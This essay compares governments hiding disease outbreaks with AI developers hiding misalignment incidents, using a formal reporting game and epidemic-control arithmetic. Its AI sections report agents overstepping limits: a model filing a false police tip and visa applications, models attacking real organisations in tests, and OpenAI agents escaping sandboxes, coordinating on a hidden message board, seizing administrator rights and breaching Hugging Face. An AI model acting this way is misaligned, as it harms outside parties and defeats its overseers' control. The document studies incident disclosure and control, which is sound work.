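# Where the comparison between concealed disease outbreaks and concealment by AI developers breaks down

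## What the comparison between hidden outbreaks and hidden AI incidents claims

Governments have sometimes hidden or delayed news of disease outbreaks on their own territory, and some of those outbreaks spread further than they would have with an early warning. People now worry that AI developers, the companies that train and run the most capable AI models, could do the same with dangerous behavior in their systems. A developer tests its own systems and keeps the records, so it may well be the first to see such behavior. If it has the same reasons to stay silent as a health ministry with a cluster of unexplained pneumonias, people outside the company might not learn of the problem while it is still small.

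The outbreak side of this comparison is old and fairly well studied. Economists have a formal model of when a government will report an outbreak, and some data to test it against. The AI side is newer and rests mostly on a series of incidents that came to light in 2026, in which AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line) did things on other people's computers that nobody had told them to do.

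### Why a government might stay silent

In November 2002 health authorities in the Chinese province of Guangdong told the national health ministry about a cluster of atypical pneumonia cases. The disease was severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until early February 2003, and it kept WHO teams out of Guangdong until early April. In late February an infected doctor from the province spent one night in a Hong Kong hotel and infected at least 16 people, including a tourist from Toronto, a flight attendant from Singapore and a businessman who travelled on to Vietnam. Malani and Laxminarayan judged that an earlier report could have saved many hundreds of lives (*Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, 2007). More than 800 people had died by the time health authorities controlled the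 disease in June 2003 (Laxminarayan and Malani, *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, 2009).

A secretive regime may be only part of the explanation for the delay, because any government can have an economic reason to put off reporting an outbreak. When Peru reported an outbreak of cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned Peruvian food. The country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and lost work.

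Reporting an outbreak can also bring medical help from WHO and other countries, which may stop a local outbreak from becoming an epidemic. A government therefore weighs this help against trade and travel bans, and sometimes decides to report. Laxminarayan and Malani cite the 2009 H1N1 swine flu as a case of prompt reporting by the country of origin.

### The reporting game

*Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models the dilemma as a signalling game with three players: the country where the outbreak starts, its trading partners, and WHO. In a signalling game, one player knows something the others do not, and they have to infer it from what that player does. Here the country has private evidence about the outbreak, but the evidence is imperfect, since a test can miss a real outbreak (a false negative) or indicate one that does not exist (a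 false positive).

The 2007 working paper has the simplest form of the game, without false positives. The country first decides how much to spend on surveillance, perhaps with a subsidy from WHO. An outbreak then occurs with some small probability, and the more the country has spent, the likelier it is to detect it. If a test comes back positive, the country decides whether to report. A report sets off two reactions at once: WHO sends medical assistance, *c*, and the trading partners impose sanctions that cost the country *S*. Finally the outbreak either fades or grows into an epidemic. The probability of an epidemic, *p*₁, falls as assistance rises, and an epidemic costs the country *y* in lives at home. The country therefore reports if

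*S* ≤ [*p*₁(0) − *p*₁(*c*)] × *y*

In words, it reports if the sanctions cost it no more than the domestic losses it expects the assistance to prevent.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an epidemic would cause the country 100 units of loss. The outbreak has a 50% chance of becoming an epidemic without medical help, and a 20% chance with the help that follows a report. Reporting therefore reduces the country's expected loss from an epidemic by 30 units, so the country will report if it expects to lose 25 from sanctions and stay silent if it expects to lose 40. This calculation leaves out deaths abroad. If the epidemic would also cause 400 units of loss in the rest of the world, reporting would reduce the world's expected loss by 150, but the country would still stay silent if it expected to lose 40 from sanctions.

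WHO has limited leverage over whether a country reports an outbreak. Subsidies for surveillance do not change that decision, because the surveillance is already done by the time the country makes it. WHO also cannot punish a country for staying silent. The less a country stands to gain on net from reporting, the less reason it has to spend money looking for disease in the first place.

Less obviously, some sanctions make countries more willing to report. Trading partners often cut back trade before any announcement because they suspect an outbreak that the country has missed or has not admitted. The country then already faces some of the sanctions that a report would bring, so reporting adds only the rest. In the example, a country that faces sanctions of 40 after a report stays silent. If its partners already impose 15 on suspicion alone, reporting adds only 25, and the country reports.

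Better tests can also discourage reporting. A more accurate test makes a report more informative, so trading partners react to it more harshly. It also makes silence more reassuring, so they relax their precautions against countries that have reported nothing. Suppose sanctions after a report rise to 50 and the penalty on suspicion drops to 5. The gap is now 45, well above the 30 that help is worth, so the country no longer has a reason to report an outbreak and has much less reason to look for one. Malani and Laxminarayan show that expected deaths can rise as a result. They claim only that better detection does not guarantee more disclosure.

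WHO also monitors rumours, such as press reports and doctors' messages, which reach the outside world whatever the government decides. In the 2011 paper, this informal surveillance is less likely to discourage disclosure than a better official test. In the 2007 version, more reliable rumours can also lead a country to spend less on its own surveillance. The harm is smaller than with better tests, because a credible rumour also brings sanctions on a country that says nothing.

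The two researchers meant the game to apply beyond disease outbreaks. Their 2007 list of parallel problems includes companies that must find and report defects in their own products, and their 2009 article adds hospitals that must decide whether to report medical errors. In the company cases, customers and investors take the place of the trading partners. They are too scattered to coordinate with any authority and can only refuse to deal with the company. Neither list mentions AI, but an AI developer could easily be added.

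### Meningitis reports from 54 African countries

A game like this shows only what follows from its assumptions. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) looks for the same behaviour in the cases of meningococcal meningitis (a bacterial infection of the lining of the brain) that 54 African countries reported to WHO between 1966 and 2002. Two policy changes in those years altered what a country stood to lose or gain by reporting.

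After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated against meningitis. The vaccine cost $55, which was too expensive for many travellers. Enforcement was uneven, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on people from countries where the disease was endemic, so a government that reported cases risked stricter enforcement against its own pilgrims. After a large epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa in 1996, WHO set up a group to supply subsidised vaccine to countries whose weekly case numbers crossed an epidemic threshold, so reporting cases could now help a country get vaccine.

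For each country and year, Laxminarayan and colleagues recorded whether the country had reported any cases, and they looked at how this changed from year to year between 1980 and 2002. They left out 1988 and 1996, when the rules were in transition. They used measles reports as a check, since neither policy concerned measles and a general rise or decline in disease reporting should have shown up there too.

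Under the Hajj rules, the share of countries reporting meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. Once vaccine was offered, it rose by about 6 points a year. Measles reporting showed no such breaks. The vaccine result is more robust. Measured against measles, it grows slightly to 6.6 points, while the Hajj effect shrinks to 3.4 points and is only weakly significant. The decline was also larger in Muslim countries, as expected if the pilgrimage caused it, but this is weak evidence because the non-Muslim group consists of about six countries.

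The differences between regions are more informative. Twenty-one of the countries lie in the "meningitis belt", where outbreaks are regular and the average country had reported four and a half times as many cases as countries elsewhere. Those governments mostly kept reporting after 1988, and nobody would have believed them if they had stopped. Reporting fell mainly outside the belt, where a government could say it had no cases and be believed, and that is also where it rose sharply after 1996. The total number of reported cases did not fall significantly under the Hajj rules, which fits the idea that the countries that stopped reporting were those with small outbreaks.

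Reporting dropped much less in the worst-hit countries, which is hard to explain if the vaccine rules simply prevented outbreaks. The later rise is harder to interpret, because WHO introduced a standard method for reporting meningitis along with the vaccine scheme, and that method surely accounts for some of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues answer that a better method should have helped most inside the belt, whereas the rise was larger outside it. They also warn that an observational study cannot prove cause. Their study does suggest that governments able to plausibly deny a small outbreak responded to the losses and benefits of reporting it, which is a more specific claim than that governments hide disease.

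### Early windows and three clocks

Small outbreaks matter because people can still do something about them. An early window is the period when a hazard exists but people can still reverse it with bearable losses. Modelling studies that Laxminarayan and colleagues cite give an estimate of this window for avian influenza. They suggest that health authorities could contain an emerging pandemic if, within three weeks of the first case, they learned of cases pointing to human-to-human transmission.

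An early window is wasted if someone could have taken an action that would have sufficed, but nobody did before the window closed. SARS came close to being a wasted window. People died because of the delay, but the world contained the disease. Laxminarayan and Malani attribute that partly to luck, since a more contagious and more virulent pathogen could have done far more damage.

The holder of the private information is the affected state in an outbreak and the developer in an AI incident. Concealment means that the holder knows of a hazard and keeps that knowledge from those who could act on it. A holder is not concealing anything if it has not noticed the hazard or is honestly unsure what it has found, as a provincial health office may be in the first days of an unusual pneumonia.

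The hazard on the AI side is misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of ends, or use of means, that its developer or user did not intend and would reject. Misalignment becomes visible in particular events, which three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, named in guidance published in October 2026. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out the definitions. A control incident is an event in which an AI agent breaks the limits its operator set without being instructed to. If an attacker tricked the agent into it, for example by planting instructions for it to read, the agencies treat the action as instructed and do not count it. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. Hoefer (2026) points out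 in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, so a serious one could take place entirely on a developer's own machines.

From outside, a holder that hid something and a holder that failed to notice it look alike, because in both cases the news comes late. To tell them apart, one has to distinguish when the event occurs, when the holder detects it, and when the holder tells others. Hoefer draws attention to these different times in connection with a strange episode in Philadelphia.

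Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, submitted a false tip through a police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. The company had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. A spam filter caught the tip before any investigator read it.

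Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). In the statement, the department calls the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. That phrase combines two delays. By Anthropic's own account, 72 of the 81 days between the tip and its disclosure to the police passed before the company knew that anything had happened. At most nine days could count as concealment, and in that time the company also shut down the test and added a check for future ones.

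SARS is a useful contrast because the delay was about as long. Some two to three months passed between the provincial report in November and the notice to WHO in early February. But the outbreak had already been detected when that period began. Officials knew throughout that people were ill, though some of the delay may have come from honest doubt about an unfamiliar illness.

Anthropic took ten weeks to find the fake tip, which was in a spam folder, because its search left milder cases until last. The company began rereading old test transcripts in July, the month its competitor OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic started with cybersecurity tests, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the search had found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.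 Anthropic then widened the search to other tests and finally to milder cases, according to its October report, which is quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026).

The October disclosure also covered 20 applications for US visas that a model had submitted to a live State Department website. PJ Media dates 19 of them to August 2025, more than a year before the disclosure. According to a White House statement reported in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so nearly all of that delay again came before Anthropic detected them.

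There are two reasons not to clear Anthropic of concealment too quickly. First, the date of detection comes from Anthropic itself. The police know when the form arrived and when the company contacted them, but they have to rely on what they were told about the time in between. Second, in the reporting game, a country with little to gain from reporting spends less on looking for outbreaks. Anthropic had the transcript from the first day. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it avoided reading it, and it searched its files for problems when it could have left them alone. But a developer that never searched its records would never know of anything to conceal, and outside observers would be no better off than if it had concealed something.

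Most published figures on delay do not separate the time a company took to notice an incident, the time it took to work out what happened, and the time it kept quiet. Manifold Security, a security company, keeps a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents with AI agents. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure is 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), and that figure combines all three periods. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), by Abraham, Chen and colleagues, applies methods from disease surveillance to AI incidents and finds a mean reporting delay of 170 days across 75 incidents with self-driving cars. The paper aims to reconstruct when events took place, and what the company knew does not matter for that purpose, although a charge of concealment depends almost entirely on it.

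### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the comparison comes down to a short argument.

1. The holder learns of the hazard before anyone else does.
2. Disclosure costs the holder.
3. Delay costs everyone, and the holder bears only part of that cost.
4. So holders will delay, and early windows will be wasted.

For outbreaks, SARS illustrates the first step and Peru the second. The third is the gap in the reporting game between one country's losses from an epidemic and the whole world's losses.

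Examples of the same steps are easy to find in AI. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that the company had not answered his question about how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Presumably only Anthropic could answer it. Reporting can also harm the developer. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, which is as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Anthropic's own disclosure in October drew a rebuke from the Philadelphia police and a warning from the White House. The counterpart to medical assistance is less clear. If a developer expects no help in return for a report, the right-hand side of the inequality above falls to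 zero, and any sanction gives the developer enough reason to stay silent.

The four steps need at least five further assumptions to form a valid argument. These assumptions are easy to overlook because they are often close to true for outbreaks.

In the reporting game, a country cannot lower the risk of an epidemic without outside assistance, so staying silent keeps away the help it needs. One assumption of the comparison is that a developer is in roughly the same position with its own AI system, holding a hazard that it cannot end alone. A government or developer that stopped the hazard by itself could keep it secret without losing the time in which it could be contained.

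The argument also assumes that the evidence is readable, meaning that the holder can tell what it has found and others can recognise it once they see it. Malani and Laxminarayan build this into their game by letting the country prove a positive test result to the rest of the world. Without readable evidence, the time to act might run out while people are still arguing in good faith about what the evidence means, and disclosure might not change that.

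Outside observers are those who can learn of the hazard without the holder's consent. The first step requires that there are none, or that they find out too late to matter. In the game, rumours violate this condition. The AI incidents of 2026 violated it too. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that rogue agents had breached, as well as the developers, among the sources from which the public learned of the incidents.

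Competition between developers complicates the second step. A country that reports cholera loses trade, and whether its neighbours sell more fish as a result matters little. Developers, however, compete for the same customers and investors, so one firm's bad news may benefit its rivals (the competitive effect) or hurt the whole industry (the contagion effect). The argument holds only if the firm that discloses expects to end up worse off, and how much worse off depends on which effect is stronger.

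Finally, the argument depends on nobody being able to force disclosure. WHO has no legal power to punish a country that stays silent, and the reporting game leaves the decision to report entirely to the country. An AI developer, however, is a company subject to the laws of a state, so the fourth step follows only if that state cannot or will not make the company disclose what it knows while there is still time to act.

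## Whether the one who hides the hazard also controls it

A virus spreads from person to person whether or not a government admits it exists. A developer runs its AI model on computers it owns or rents, and can switch the model off. If this contrast holds, a developer could hide a dangerous model for months without the danger growing. The assumption that whoever hides a hazard cannot end it alone would then be false for AI.

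The contrast is roughly right, but both halves have exceptions. Governments have ways to control an outbreak they have not announced, and a developer that can switch a model off may leave it running.

### What twenty days of silence do to an outbreak

If the number of cases doubles every 5 days and the government says nothing for 20 days, 10 cases become 160 after four doublings. If each patient has 20 contacts, health workers then have to trace 3,200 people instead of the 200 they would have had to trace at the start. A delay can push an outbreak beyond what the available staff can handle, even if they do everything right from then on.

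Not every disease is equally unforgiving. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, worked out when two simple measures can end an outbreak without a vaccine or a drug: isolating people who have symptoms, and tracing and quarantining their contacts. The basic reproduction number, *R*₀, is the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. The generation time, *T*, is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. In its early stages an outbreak doubles in roughly

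ln(2) × *T* / (*R*₀ − 1)

days. A disease with an *R*₀ of 2 and a generation time of about a week doubles every 5 days, as in the example.

Whether isolation works also depends on *θ*, the share of transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms yet or never develop any. If health workers isolate a share *ε* of patients as soon as symptoms appear, each infected person goes on to infect an average of

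*R*₀ × (1 − *ε* + *εθ*)

others, and the outbreak dies out if this number is below 1. Take a disease with an *R*₀ of 3 and health workers who isolate 90% of patients. If 10% of transmission happens without symptoms, each case leads to 0.57 new ones and the outbreak shrinks. If 40% does, each case leads to 1.38 and the outbreak keeps growing.

SARS resembled the easier case. Fraser and colleagues put its *θ* below 11% and concluded that isolating patients effectively was enough to control it. They estimated 30% to 50% for pandemic influenza and more than 80% for HIV. In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues give the same factor as a key reason the virus behind COVID-19 still circulates while SARS is gone.

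These formulas don't include public announcements, so a government that quietly found and isolated its patients would reduce transmission as much as one that announced it was doing so. Concealing an outbreak does not stop it, but control measures can, even if they are kept secret.

But isolation works much better when people know what to look for. Fraser and colleagues recommended publicising a detailed description of the symptoms as soon as possible, partly so that people would isolate themselves. During the SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, patients at first waited days before going to hospital, and public announcements helped to shorten the wait. Such a wait raises *θ* in the formula, because a patient who stays at home infects people just as one without symptoms would. If secrecy raised *θ* from 10% to 40% in the example, it would turn a shrinking outbreak into a growing one.

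Some governments have tried to respond to an outbreak while hiding which disease it was. The National Research Council's *Sustaining Global Surveillance and Response to Emerging Zoonotic Diseases* (2009) mentions that officials in India reported cholera as gastroenteritis, and that officials in Thailand first reported avian influenza as avian cholera. A false name lets officials treat patients or kill sick birds while denying the real problem, but it also leads doctors and farmers abroad, and many at home, to look for the wrong disease.

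Denial can also keep a government from starting control measures, because it is hard to run a national campaign against a disease while officially playing it down. When foot-and-mouth disease broke out in Argentina in July 2000, the government did not acknowledge how far it had spread, and it created no eradication programme until April 2001. By the end of the outbreak in January 2002, nearly 2.8 million cattle had been exposed.

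Pandemic influenza is the hardest outbreak to control in secret. Longini, Nizam and colleagues (2005), in *Containing Pandemic Influenza at the Source*, simulated the spread of a new strain among 500,000 people in rural Southeast Asia (population figure from CIDRAP, *Two studies model containment strategies for pandemic flu*). Health workers in the simulation gave antiviral drugs to people around the known cases, among other measures. A prepared response had a high probability of containing the strain if *R*₀ was below 1.60. Before the paper came out, Longini thought the response would have to begin within two or three weeks of the start of the outbreak, according to Scientific American.

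The window is so short because cases double quickly. Fraser and colleagues used a mean of 3 days for the timing of influenza transmission. With an *R*₀ of 1.6, the doubling formula then gives a doubling time of about three and a half days, so cases increase more than 60-fold in three weeks. A country that takes two weeks to notice the outbreak has one week left to confirm it, report it and get help.

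A government without enough of the antiviral drug could not have used this strategy in secret, because it would have needed help from WHO, which held a stockpile in the region. So the premise is close to true for influenza, since a state that hid the outbreak would probably lose control of it. With SARS, a competent and lucky government might have ended the outbreak without telling anyone.

### A model that is off, in use or out of reach

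For an AI model, what silence does depends on what the developer does with the model in the meantime.

If the developer switches the model off and secures it so that nobody can steal a copy or restart one by mistake, the model adds no further risk, however long the developer stays silent.

If the developer keeps using the model, the risk adds up with each run. Suppose employees run it 1,000 times a day, and each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious breach. Over 30 days, that makes 30,000 runs and an average of three breaches. The chance of at least one breach is about 50% after a week and about 95% after 30 days (1 − 0.9999^30,000).

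This is bad, but the daily risk does not grow as it can in an outbreak. The chance of a breach is just under 10% on day 30, the same as on day 1. The developer can halve the expected number of breaches by halving the number of runs, and can stop adding risk by stopping the runs. Someone hiding an outbreak has no equivalent way to stop a hundred infected people from being contagious.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and real rates are hard to find. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran agents with internet access that it had deliberately left open. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12, the agents took actions that nobody had approved. Such actions vary widely in seriousness, though, and these runs were tests under particular conditions. If 1 in 800 of the runs with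 unapproved actions led to a serious breach, the overall rate would be close to 1 in 10,000.

The calculation also treats the runs as independent, which they may not be. If one agent can leave useful information where later agents find it, a success in one run raises the chance of success in the next. The risk per run then rises over time, so even a model that has never left the developer's computers starts to behave a little like a pathogen.

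Copies of an AI model running outside the developer's control could spread like a disease. If each copy set up, on average, more than one further copy before someone removed it, their number would grow exponentially. The developer could not shut them down without help from the owners of the computers they ran on, and those owners would need a description of what to look for, much as doctors need a description of symptoms. Nobody knows how fast copies could multiply, because large models need a lot of specialised computing power, which limits where they can run.

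### Quiet repair

These three states lead to two opposite conclusions about secrecy.

Reassuringly, a developer can repair the problem quietly. If it switches the model off on the day it notices something wrong, it can spend two months working out what happened and tell nobody, and there is still time to act. Quiet repair also seems to be routine. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, an anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes (isolated test environments) before and that staff always tried to patch them. The employee thought it was impossible to patch everything a creative AI could do.

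But control also makes a hazard easier to keep hidden. A government that hides a growing epidemic usually has limited time before patients turn up in hospitals elsewhere, as they did in Hong Kong and Toronto. A developer that has switched off its model has no such deadline, so it can keep the secret for years and switch the model back on when it thinks the problem is fixed.

Other developers may have the same problem without knowing it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face, both Anthropic and Meta said their own models had hacked real systems during tests. They might have found out anyway, but they would have had one less reason to look if OpenAI had fixed its problem quietly.

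Control also affects the developer's decision in the reporting game. The better the developer thinks it can manage the hazard alone, the less it values the help that would follow a report, even if it overestimates its ability.

Suppose a breach would do a developer 100 units of harm. The developer believes that its own fix has cut the chance of a breach to 2%, and that outside experts could cut it to 1%. Disclosure then seems worth only 1 unit, so the developer stays silent if bad publicity would do it 2 units of harm. But if the fix has actually left the chance at 40%, and the experts could have cut it to 10%, disclosure was worth 30 units.

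Fixing a hazard without disclosing it is safe only if the developer has control over the hazard and uses it, but a developer needs only to believe it has control to decide to stay silent.

Luck can easily produce that belief. Thompson and colleagues point out that an outbreak can fade out by chance rather than because people brought it under control. With the numbers above, a developer that applies a useless fix and keeps running the model still has a 50% chance of a week without a breach, and after such a week it may well conclude that the fix worked.

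People can also mean different things by "under control". For an outbreak, Thompson and colleagues distinguish between ending all transmission in an area, keeping each case from infecting more than one other person on average, and keeping the number of severe cases tolerable. An engineer who reports that a model is contained may likewise mean that it is off, which removes the risk. But the engineer may mean only that the model can no longer use one particular route, or that someone is watching it, and in those cases the risk remains.

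### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten or handled contaminated meat. In 1992 Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the deaths. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, published by Matthew Meselson and colleagues in 1994, mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the facility, and farm animals had died further along the same line. The line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak.

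Sverdlovsk is an exception to the contrast between states that cannot control a pathogen and companies that can control a model. The Soviet state concealed a hazard that came from its own facility, and inhaled anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so concealment could not make the outbreak spread once the leak stopped. The state was in much the same position as a developer that has switched off a model after it did some damage.

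The Sverdlovsk facility seems to have stopped its 1979 anthrax leak quickly. Ken Alibek, who later became a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that workers had left out a filter and that somebody noticed within hours. His account is second-hand.

Although the state controlled the facility, it could not control the spores that had already escaped, so silence was still dangerous. Inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness, and antibiotics taken during that time can prevent it. People in Sverdlovsk kept falling ill for about six weeks. If the military knew of the release within hours, it could have told doctors which part of the city had been downwind, before most victims had symptoms.

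The authorities did quietly take some control measures. They handed out antibiotics and, from mid-April, vaccinated residents of the affected district, while still blaming the meat. Nobody knows how many more people an honest warning on the first day would have saved. But there was an early period when people who had breathed in the spores could still be helped, and the false explanation made this harder because it led doctors to ask what patients had eaten when they should have asked where patients had been.

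The secret then held for 13 years. No infected traveller carried the disease to another country, and in 1988 Soviet doctors presented the meat story to American scientists, some of whom found it plausible. The state had repaired the leak but kept the weapons programme that caused it. According to Alibek, the programme moved its anthrax production during those years to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which he later ran.

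Switching off an AI model has the same limit. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, a model published a malicious software package and 15 computers installed it. Anthropic could stop the model at any time, but that would not remove the package from those computers. Their owners had to know about it, just as people whose passwords an agent has stolen need to know to change them.

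### From a note in May to an intrusion in July

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other people upload. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to get material that would help them pass the test. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

The fullest chronology comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis the same day, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI is therefore the main source for the earlier weeks. Its account is unflattering to the company, which makes it somewhat more believable.

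On 12 May an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note in an internal software repository asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own, and over time the notes became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the open internet. Around the same time an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, also stress that the company knew this in late May.

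OpenAI had as much control at that point as it would ever have. The agents ran on its computers, in training runs it had started and could stop. The intrusion began 46 days after 26 May, more than twice the three weeks allowed in the influenza models.

A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the repository to post messages to each other and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to be stopped. This is the clearest case in the chronology of a company that had control and did not use it. The decision may have looked reasonable at the time, since a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

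A week later the agents' traffic brought the repository down. This time the responders found that agents had given themselves administrator rights. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI took the repository offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed the tests on 7 July.

Apart from the notice to the software maker, this quiet repair took place entirely within the company. It was quick, and there is no reason to doubt that the staff meant it to work, but it failed within about a day. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the internet again, and that afternoon agents set up a new message board. Some of these agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and internet access still existed. The repair had closed particular routes, but the agents kept looking for new ones,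 for reasons that are disputed.

OpenAI believed it had control when it restarted the tests, partly because the people who had to decide lacked information that others in the company had. According to its report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time that the message board existed, or what it meant that agents were writing to each other. But an internal team had seen the board in late May, and responders had seen it again on 27 June.

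Whether this window was wasted depends on whether OpenAI could have done something that would have prevented the intrusion. On 20 July, once it knew what had happened, OpenAI blocked the hacking test completely and, as a first step, cut off all outside network access for work of this kind. It did so within about a day. If it had done the same on 6 July and kept the tests off until it understood the agents' behaviour, the intrusion would very probably not have happened. OpenAI itself writes, with the benefit of hindsight, that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

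In early July nobody at OpenAI had seen its agents break into another company on this scale, so the danger is easier to recognize in hindsight. But pausing a test does far less harm than quarantining a city or slaughtering a national herd, so a developer can reasonably do it on a suspicion. A health ministry needs strong evidence before it imposes measures that ruin people's livelihoods. In this respect it was easier for OpenAI to act early, but it still failed to do so.

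Disclosure played a smaller part. OpenAI recognised on 20 July that its agents were probably behind the intrusion, told Hugging Face the same day and told the public the next day. It had not noticed the attack before then, so it can hardly have concealed it. Its silence about the warning signs of May and June is harder to judge. On 26 May some agents had already used other people's exposed login tokens to write to Hugging Face's site, although OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. An early warning might have put Hugging Face on its guard, but stopping the tests would have been a surer remedy, and OpenAI could have done that without anyone's help.

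A developer can control a hazard well before it knows the hazard exists, as OpenAI's discovery of the attack shows. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been hacked. The following day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected. Two days later an alarm went off in OpenAI's systems over what looked like a separate matter, and staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours afterwards. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail.

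Sources familiar with OpenAI's training, quoted in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the volume of data these produce. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters story contained several inaccuracies but did not say which. If the sources are right, OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any moment between 11 and 13 July but did not know there was anything to stop.

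There was also very little time to respond once the attack had begun. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several groups of its servers. In May and June there had been time for meetings and second opinions, but a person who went home for the night could have missed most of this escalation. By comparison, an outbreak that doubles every 5 days grows by about 8% in 13 hours.

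Even turning the model off took OpenAI several days. On 19 July, agents built on a different internal model found files that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights in the repository. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models at the centre of the attack, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after recognising its part in the intrusion, OpenAI found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had still been running with little traffic.

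## How evidence of misalignment differs from a clinical case

When OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue in June 2026, they knew what the agents were doing but had to judge what it meant. A health officer with a positive laboratory result has an easier job. The comparison between outbreaks and AI incidents assumes that the evidence is easy to interpret. That is much closer to true for a known disease than for misalignment, though a new disease can remain unexplained for weeks.

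### Patients and transcripts

Doctors in different countries can agree on what counts as a case because they share a case definition, a list of criteria that a patient must meet. During the SARS outbreak, WHO asked doctors to report anyone with a fever above 38°C, a cough or difficulty breathing, and recent contact with a patient or travel to an affected area. Doctors can then use a laboratory test to check for something they cannot see at the bedside. Once researchers know the cause, doctors can also infer from a positive test how the illness spreads and how long to isolate the patient, because the same virus causes every case.

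A developer usually starts with a transcript, a log of the model's reasoning text, its commands and the responses to them. Suppose a transcript shows a model guessing a password and reading a stranger's files. This is clearly forbidden, but the model may be one that will break into any system to finish a task, or one that mistook the stranger's server for part of an exercise. The commands look the same in both cases, though the two models may behave very differently later.

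Whether an agent did something is a separate question from why it did it, and Lemieux and Abouzeid rate their confidence in each answer. For 13 of the 16 entries in their table of agent incidents, they have high confidence that an autonomous agent did what the record describes. They have high confidence in the explanation for only one entry, a set of academic experiments with pricing agents, because they reserve that rating for explanations that rest on a controlled comparison or independent corroboration. These ratings are the judgements of two researchers.

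The US agencies define a control incident as an agent breaking its operator's limits without being instructed to. This is a kind of case definition, and it leaves out motive as WHO's list of symptoms left out cause. But it is harder to establish that an agent broke a limit than that a patient has a fever. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed, models attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, which was false, and had not told them which systems they were allowed to attack. Whether they broke a limit depends on whether one reads the statement about internet access as a rule or as a mistaken description.

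### One laboratory result and three bad signs

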